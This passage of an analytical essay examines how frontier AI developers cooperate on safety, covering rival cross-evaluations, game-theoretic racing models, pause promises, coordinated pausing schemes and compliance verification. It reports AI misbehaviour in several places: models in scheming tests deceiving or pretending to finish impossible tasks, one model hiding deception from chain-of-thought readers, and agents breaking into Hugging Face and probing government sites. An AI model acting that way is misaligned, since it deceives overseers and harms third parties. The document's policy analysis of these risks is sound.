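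A developer that gives up revenue to cooperate, for example by delaying a model for more safety tests, may lose customers to rivals that do not. The distillation case is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would accept a joint delay. It is better evidence that they can exchange sensitive information through a common body, which they would probably also need to do under an agreement that reduced their revenue. A harder test would be whether a member uses that body to tell its rivals about a serious flaw found only in its own model.

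Shared interests did not solve the problem either. In September 2026, American developers were still warning the authorities about distillation, and China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Martindale (2026) noted in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but copiers can also buy records of conversations from third parties. Warnings about suspicious accounts do little to prevent this, because an ordinary customer may have held the conversations.

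### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

It is harder for a company to let a rival look for faults in its product and publish them than to share a warning about a common enemy. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

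For the tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model. An external filter can block a dangerous answer before the tester sees it, which makes it hard to learn how the model itself behaves. The results therefore reflect the models' own tendencies, and an ordinary user of the finished products would have had more protection.

| OpenAI's test | What the model faced | Main result |
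|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users tried to extract a hidden password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, but errors in automatic grading explained most of the gap |
| Keeping to a role | Students and others pressed a maths tutor to give away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did well, and Sonnet 4 beat Opus 4 by a wide margin |
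| Factual questions | Difficult questions without access to the web | The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 situations that tempted the model to deceive, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, while Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

The factual test shows why a single score can mislead. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more information. Someone who wants a useful assistant might prefer o3, while Claude might suit people who cannot check the answers. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the right balance lay between the two.

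In some of the scheming tests, a model had promised not to use a powerful tool and then found that the tool would help it succeed. In others, it had to choose between admitting that a programming task was impossible and pretending to have finished it. OpenAI found almost no difference between its models and Anthropic's, even though the tests might have been expected to favor Anthropic's. OpenAI had developed almost all of these situations to expose faults in its own smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

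Anthropic tested whether models would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves, and found none seriously misaligned. The reasoning model o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to comply with harmful requests, including some about making drugs, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported. OpenAI accepted that its models could improve and pointed to progress in GPT-5, which it had released earlier that month.

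OpenAI wrote that the findings broadly matched its own research priorities and confirmed the strength of its reasoning models. It also valued tests of matters it had studied less, such as how a model behaves when it discovers wrongdoing. A rival's tests are useful partly because they reflect different guesses about what might go wrong. But they allow only rough comparisons between models. OpenAI found some of its test conversations by attacking particular models, then replayed them word for word to others, which might have had different weak points. It advised readers not to draw sweeping conclusions.

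The exercise did fairly little harm to either company, because GPT-5 was already on sale when Anthropic published its criticisms of the older OpenAI models, and neither side had found anything alarming. Nobody yet knows whether a company would let a rival publish a result that could delay an important launch.

### Why testing a rival is hard to repeat

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew access to its models from another team at OpenAI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, which Anthropic's terms forbid. Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

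Even if the dispute was unrelated, it points to a practical difficulty. Thorough safety tests and distillation both involve collecting many answers from a model, so the company under test cannot easily tell from the questions alone what its rival will do with the answers.

In 2026, lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and possible dangers. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. These terms appear in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

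The deal was modest, since tests of released models cannot prevent an unsafe release or reveal hidden progress. If two companies that had already done something similar could not agree even on that, an agreement to open up unreleased models looks harder still. One failed negotiation is too little evidence for Ehsan's broader claim that no voluntary safety agreement can escape a structural trap, especially as the companies went on cooperating in other ways. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three are also planning a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

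A developer can also test its rivals' products without a special agreement. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to provoke harmful behaviour in AI agents, using its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The tests therefore included models from Chinese developers and others outside any arrangement between OpenAI and Anthropic. An agreement could give the tester things a paying customer does not get, such as relaxed safeguards, help in interpreting the results and, if the parties were willing, access to models that are not yet on sale.

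### Joint research and the AI Safety Fund

Rivals can also work together on safety problems. In 2025, researchers from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They considered this a fragile but effective way to notice when a model may be scheming. The Forum published a brief on the same subject in January 2026.

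The cross-evaluation showed this fragility. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this down quite openly. Opus 4 often deceived without using language that would have given it away, so its deception would have been harder to catch by reading its working. Commercial pressure could make reading a model's working even less useful. If a new way of training made models more capable but their working unreadable, a company that refused to use it might fall behind. An agreement to keep the working readable might prevent that, but publishing a joint paper would not.

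Through the Forum's AI Safety Fund, the members also pay for independent research on testing advanced models. The fund started in 2023 with more than $10 million, according to PulseAugur's *Frontier Model Forum names new director, launches $10M AI safety fund*. The Forum announced a first round of grants in April 2024 and more recipients in December 2025. The companies are much larger now than when the fund began, and Anthropic alone took in $10 million about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. These grants are useful, but they don't require any member to reveal a secret or delay a product.

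### When information makes a race worse

Information about capabilities can make developers more careful or less careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compared the same three states of knowledge as Armstrong and colleagues did, but in their model a lead improves a developer's chances of winning without guaranteeing a win. The more a small lead improves those chances, the more decisive the race is, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

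In their model, whether disclosing capabilities helps depends largely on how big a gap it reveals between competitors. If the gap is wide, they have less reason to cut corners, because a little extra speed is unlikely to change the result, but if they are nearly level they have more reason to, because it could decide who wins.

The rules of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the highest score always wins, make the effect easy to calculate. Take two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, and suppose each knows only its own. If the rival sets its safety at half its capability, a team with capability *c* and safety *s* wins with probability 2(*c* − *s*). With full enmity it values only a win that does not end in disaster, so it maximises

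2(*c* − *s*) × *s*

and the best choice is *s* = *c*/2. Both teams doing this is an equilibrium. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety instead equals its lead. Here is what happens when the leader's capability is 0.8.

| What the leader knows | Its safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | 0.4 | 60% |
| The rival is at 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The rival is at 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
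| The rival is at 0.7 | 0.1 | 90% |

Disclosure makes this race safer if the rival is less than half as capable as the leader, and more dangerous if it is more than half as capable. The two effects cancel on average in this example because the rival is equally likely to be at any level of capability below the leader's. They would not cancel among developers already known to be close in capability. By this reasoning, if the companies at the top of the late 2026 rankings exchanged test scores, they would be more likely to raise the risk than to lower it.

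The calculation assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once. Developers who can respond to each other may benefit from the same information, so a disclosure is more likely to help if it is regular, the recipient can check it, and it arrives while there is still time to react. A single announcement that a company has nearly caught up meets none of these conditions.

It also matters whether the information helps a rival catch up. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected openness about safety measures and developers' goals to be beneficial. He was less sure about sharing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities, because this could shrink the leader's advantage just as advanced AI arrived, leaving it less time to work on safety. He still thought that greater openness would mostly benefit society in the short term.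 Developers can reduce the risk of helping rivals by sharing the results of safety tests without the methods that made the model so capable. However, simply showing that an approach works can help rivals, as OpenAI's o1 may have done.

The balance of benefit and risk in sharing information about a flaw depends on whether developers can repair their models before attackers learn of it. Telling fewer developers makes a leak less likely but leaves more models unrepaired.

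Unlike news about who is ahead, news about danger can change how every firm values racing. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, permanent pacing is possible if both firms put the hazard at 0.9, but not if they put it at 0.3. A test result that convinced both to raise their estimate from 0.3 to 0.9 could therefore make cooperation possible, and a reassuring result could end it. The evidence has to convince every firm near the frontier, since the least worried one can set the pace for the rest. A warning shared only among the Forum's six members would not reach SpaceX or the Chinese developers.

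## Promises to slow down and what makes them credible

Even developers who agree that a model is dangerous may not slow down without some assurance that the others will too. The easiest way to give that assurance is to promise. AI companies have made several promises of this kind since 2018, with mixed results.

### Why a bare promise is weak

A firm that plans to race can promise caution as easily as a firm that plans to be cautious. In the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, a reckless firm gets 5 if its rival is cautious and 2 if its rival is also reckless. A firm therefore has reason to promise caution whatever it intends to do, and a rival that understands this will ignore the promise.

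In the stag hunt, both firms prefer mutual caution. But a firm that has privately decided to be reckless still has the same motive to promise caution, because it gets 3 against a cautious rival and only 2 against a reckless one. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

A promise is more credible if the firm would lose something by breaking it. A firm could put down a deposit, sign a contract with penalties, or recruit staff who would leave if it broke its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm with a cautious rival gets 5 points for being reckless and 4 for being cautious, so an expected loss of just over 1 point is enough to make keeping the promise the better choice. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If outsiders would notice a breach only a quarter of the time, the penalty has to exceed 4 points, which is as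 much as the firm gets from cooperating. Penalties can be smaller when breaches are easier to detect.

A company can also decide in advance what will make it stop, such as a certain score on a test of hacking ability. It then has less room to weigh safety against revenue when a rival releases a better model. The trigger isn't fully automatic, though, because someone has to judge whether the model has reached it, and that is usually the company itself.

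A firm can promise to slow down on condition that its rivals do. This protects it from slowing down alone, so it can promise more. But if every firm waits for the others to go first, they can all keep their promises without anyone slowing down.

### A contract that binds all five developers or none

In an assurance contract, each party signs a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed, so no party has to slow down first. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

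Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to slow down or race. If all five slow down, each gets a payoff of 4. A developer that slows down while any other races gets 0, because it loses customers and the danger remains. A developer that races gets 3 if the other four slow down and 2 otherwise.

Without a contract, a firm has to trust all four rivals at once. If it thinks each will slow down with probability *q*, independently of the others, slowing down pays when

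4*q*⁴ ≥ 3*q*⁴ + 2(1 − *q*⁴)

which means *q* must be at least about 90%. With only one rival and the same payoffs, two thirds was enough.

Now suppose the five firms can sign a contract to slow down that takes effect only once all five have signed. If the firms then comply with it, the payoffs are as follows.

| | This firm signs | This firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The other four all sign** | 4 | 2 |
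| **At least one other refuses** | 2 | 2 |

Signing can never leave a firm worse off, so it is worth doing even if the firm sees only a 5% chance that the others will sign. The firm doesn't risk stopping alone, because nobody stops until everyone is bound. It also can't refuse to sign and then profit from the others' restraint, because its refusal releases them too.

A firm also gains nothing by signing if another firm is certain to refuse, so five firms that each expect a refusal might never sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed fixing this by paying signatories a small sum if the contract fails. If that payment is worth 0.1, a signatory gets 2.1 instead of 2 when someone else refuses, and signing becomes the better choice whatever the others do. A government that wanted developers to slow down could offer such a payment fairly cheaply.

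The contract does much less to prevent cheating once firms have signed. Suppose a firm that races alone gets 5 instead of 3. With the contract in force, each firm gets 4 if all keep their word, but a firm that secretly races while the others comply gets 5. If one firm cheats, the four honest ones get 0, which is worse than the 2 they had without a contract. If all five cheat, each gets 2 again. So a firm that means to keep its word could end up worse off by signing. Penalties or a grim trigger might deter cheating, but only if the others find out in time. The contract also doesn't restrain a sixth developer that hasn't signed it.

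### Promises from 2018 to June 2026

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If rivals believed such a promise, it could reduce the pressure on the leader to hurry when the race is close. But OpenAI set no penalty for breaking it and left itself to judge whether a rival was close enough to AGI and shared its values. By late 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, and the two were still competing hard. The problem with the promise is that this does not clearly break it.

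In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, a few months later.

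The letter gave a laboratory willing to pause no way to make its pause conditional on others pausing too. Amodei instead objects that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them in the extra time. This view is convenient for the head of a company that kept training models, but the benefit of any pause does depend on what people do with the time.

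Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards allowed. The commitment depended on Anthropic's own tests, so in principle the company would have paused even if every other developer kept going.

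Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training while Anthropic's competitors raced ahead would not have helped anyone. The new policy added that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

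Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, worried that with fixed thresholds gone, the danger might rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Under the old policy, a particular capability could have set one off.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to Anthropic's reasoning. In the model, a firm that is level with a rival determined to race cannot make anyone safer by stopping. But competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. A commitment that lapses when competition becomes fierce gives no protection in the conditions it was written for. Withdrawing the promise also gives rivals a reason to trust Anthropic's future promises less.

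The next promise came in June 2026, when Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause, if other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same, as quoted by Lawfare. That month it also became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

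Lawfare's article treats the statement as remarkable because a market leader was saying it might halt its most lucrative work. But saying that one expects to pause is weaker than committing to it, and the quoted sentence doesn't specify which rivals count, how long the pause would last or what would make it verifiable. OpenAI and Google could have issued the same statement, and all three companies could then have carried on as before. To turn such statements into an assurance contract, the companies would need to agree on terms and a date on which they would all stop.

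### July to December 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They argued that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that there was not yet a way to slow down together.

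According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the statement soon had 1,224 signatures. A count that evening found 546 signatories from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google (2%). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Staff of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

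The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the option to do so, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the wording too soft. Readers might take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape from test environments, while some signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and wise, because it let people with different fears sign the same text.

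The statement is worth almost nothing as a promise, because its signatories didn't commit to doing anything. Its usefulness is closer to that of the first of Askell and colleagues' strategies, because it showed senior people at rival companies that they shared the same worry.

By early September, OpenAI's leaders were going further. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 11 September 2026).

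Amodei's essay, published the next day, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which Amodei thought had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei thought that slowing down enough to gain even a year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

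The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
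3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic made only the first step unconditional, which makes sense if the main obstacle is that rivals cannot check each other's promises.

Altman replied the same day in a message reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He agreed on the need to pace and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, but did not offer a limit on speed. Musk also quickly supported the essay, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Hassabis had already backed a pause in January, if every competitor joined.

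On 14 September, President Trump mocked the push for a slowdown in a series of social media posts and called the fears about AI "a hoax". After President Xi's visit later that month, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But he did not oppose every part of the plan. At the end of September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, and Amodei wrote that the accord advocated something similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

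By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun to keep the promise about evaluators. Anthropic had started working with them, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Shared limits on speed were still only proposals. OpenAI had said in the autumn that it would soon publish ideas for combining collective action by developers with government intervention, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

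On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he asks for legislation. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which appears to conflict with the June statement that Anthropic expected to join a verifiable pause. The two are compatible if Amodei meant a general halt and the company meant a short, coordinated one. A rival would probably want to clarify whether that is what they meant before relying on the June statement.

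### What companies have stopped on their own

While the leaders of these companies were explaining that nobody could slow down alone, two of the companies did so briefly.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Some runs resumed fairly quickly, but many were still on hold on 18 August |
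| By 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| From August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |
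| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

The attack on Hugging Face was one cause of OpenAI's summer pauses. The other was a trigger that OpenAI had written in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out this level of hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. It slowed development as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

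OpenAI acted because Astra might have crossed the threshold, though a narrow reading of the rule didn't require it to. The episode also shows the weakness of letting a company judge whether it has reached its own threshold. In July, outside experts had told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development". OpenAI did not confirm this. Under the framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject the group's advice, though a board committee oversees the decision.

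The best account of the cost is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no monetary figure. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike the two-week pause, this extra computing will continue for as long as the monitoring does. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

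OpenAI's September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI announced the pause shortly after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites over the summer. It said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. No outsider had to agree that the safeguards were good enough. Days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

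Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. The company meant to use the time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

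In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day waiting period would do more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland considers these figures very uncertain, and his model may slightly underestimate the effect of the six-week delay. Still, a delay that sets a company back against its competitors may barely change when the danger arrives.

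These episodes count against the strongest form of the claim that no developer can afford to slow down alone. Two leading developers did so publicly and still held the top two places in Artificial Analysis' ranking in mid-November. But the stops whose length is known lasted weeks at most, and each company kept working on other things. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, because its agents had attacked another company and compromised part of its own research systems. Carrying on unchanged would have been a risk to OpenAI whatever its rivals did. A firm that stops to fix a hazard in its own laboratory may not be willing to stop for six months so that the whole field can catch up on safety.

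The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced also came at different times, OpenAI's in the summer and September and Anthropic's in November. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced developer, so pausing in turn reduces it much less than pausing together.

### Coordinated pausing

A scheme from 2023 would turn one company's pause into everyone's. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed five steps:

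1. Developers, or outsiders working with them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and the developers put suitable safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

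In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did something close to all of these except the third. It tested Astra, could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability, slowed down, and added safeguards. Its rivals learned of this from the news and had no obligation to respond.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on what counts as sufficiently dangerous is harder.

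Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes the developers stop. Each has a fairly obvious weak point.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure after a model fails its tests | A firm can resist the pressure or keep the failure quiet |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Signatories have to detect breaches, and competition law may stand in the way |
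| Shared auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and agrees to pause if any client's model fails | Everything depends on the auditor, and a developer can decline to hire it |
| Legal requirement | A law that requires both the tests and the pauses | It reaches only developers under that government's authority |

The voluntary version is little more than a promise. The pausing agreement could be an assurance contract, under which no developer is bound until all are. With a shared auditor, the firms would not need to negotiate directly with each other. The auditor would also decide whether a model had failed, which deals with the weakness in OpenAI's trigger. A law is the hardest version to withdraw from and gives developers the best reason to believe that their domestic rivals will comply.

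Joining the scheme means pausing more often. If five developers each have a 10% chance of failing the tests in a given year, independently of one another, a developer that paused only for its own failures would pause about once a decade on average. Under the scheme, it would pause whenever any of the five failed, and the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But each pause puts a developer at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals have stopped too.

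The scheme also changes developers' incentive to look for problems in their own models. A developer that would have to pause alone after a failed test has a reason not to test very hard. If a failure stops everyone, the developer falls less far behind by finding and reporting a problem. But its rivals have a reason to dispute the result, since they would be stopping work because of another developer's model. Developers would need to agree in advance on which tests count and which work has to stop.

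On 1 December 2026 OpenAI made a similar proposal, but without the rule that one developer's failure stops the rest. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, whereas under shared rules each would know what its rivals had to do. It wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify the threshold or how developers would pass.

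OpenAI also published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had changed over time. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. A common measure would help developers write a trigger that means the same thing at every company. Perplexity would be a rough measure, because later training can make a model much better at hacking or AI research without much improving its ability to predict text.

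## Checking compliance: standards bodies, auditors and technical verification

Amodei's proposed limits on speed and OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would need someone to check that developers kept to them. How hard that is depends on what the developers have promised. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check than a limit on algorithmic research, because a large run occupies thousands of chips for months and a better algorithm may fit in a short file.

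### What an inspector could see

| What the agreement covers | What an inspector could observe | What a developer could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, electricity use, cloud bills, logs and saved copies of the model | Work split between sites or labelled as something else |
| Unreleased models used inside the company | The models and the logs of who uses them | A model missing from the list the inspector receives |
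| Safety tests | The questions, the answers and the result of repeating the test | Half-hearted testing, or a tamer version of the model |
| Better algorithms | Code, research notes and surprisingly good results for the computation used | An idea that only a few researchers know |

Training runs are the easiest of these to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studied how states could check work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. A developer working at that scale has to buy or rent the chips, pay for the power and involve many staff.

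An unreleased model is harder to find because it can run on the same chips as a released one, so an inspector visiting the data centre would see no difference. Inspectors need access to the company's internal systems, which the assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are meant to have. Even with that access, they have to trust that the company's list of models is complete.

An inspector can repeat a safety test, but the result depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails to break into a computer on the first attempt may succeed with better tools or more time. The inspector also has to confirm that the model being tested is the one the company uses.

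Algorithms leave the least evidence, and improvements in them weaken limits on everything else. Suppose that each year researchers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. After two years, developers could stay within a fixed limit on computation and still train a model that would originally have needed nine times that limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that limits would have to fall over time. Lower limits are harder to enforce, because more developers could break them with smaller sites.

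In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues argued that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for outsiders to test against evidence. "We used no more than 10²⁷ operations to train any model this year" is verifiable if outsiders can get the evidence, whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test. They recommended producing such evidence through institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as records of how a company built a system) and hardware (such as precise measurement of the computing power a project uses).

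### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Companies and governments have so far worked mainly on institutions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the body's reported tasks as setting standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certifying outside auditors.

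The founders first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so they went ahead without the government. The Information reported that they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch or set out what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

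The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

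If a standards body had no government backing, a developer that disliked an audit could leave and go on selling its models. Leaving could still be expensive if large customers, insurers or investors insisted on membership, but the body's founders would have to persuade them to insist.

### The White House Accord

The administration chose voluntary commitments instead. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

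The signatories agreed to adopt internal controls on their models, assign a team to act on the risks it finds, bring in outside assessors and have an independent committee of the board review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start.

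The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on several. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in xAI's place.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
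| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check whether it has kept to the Accord |

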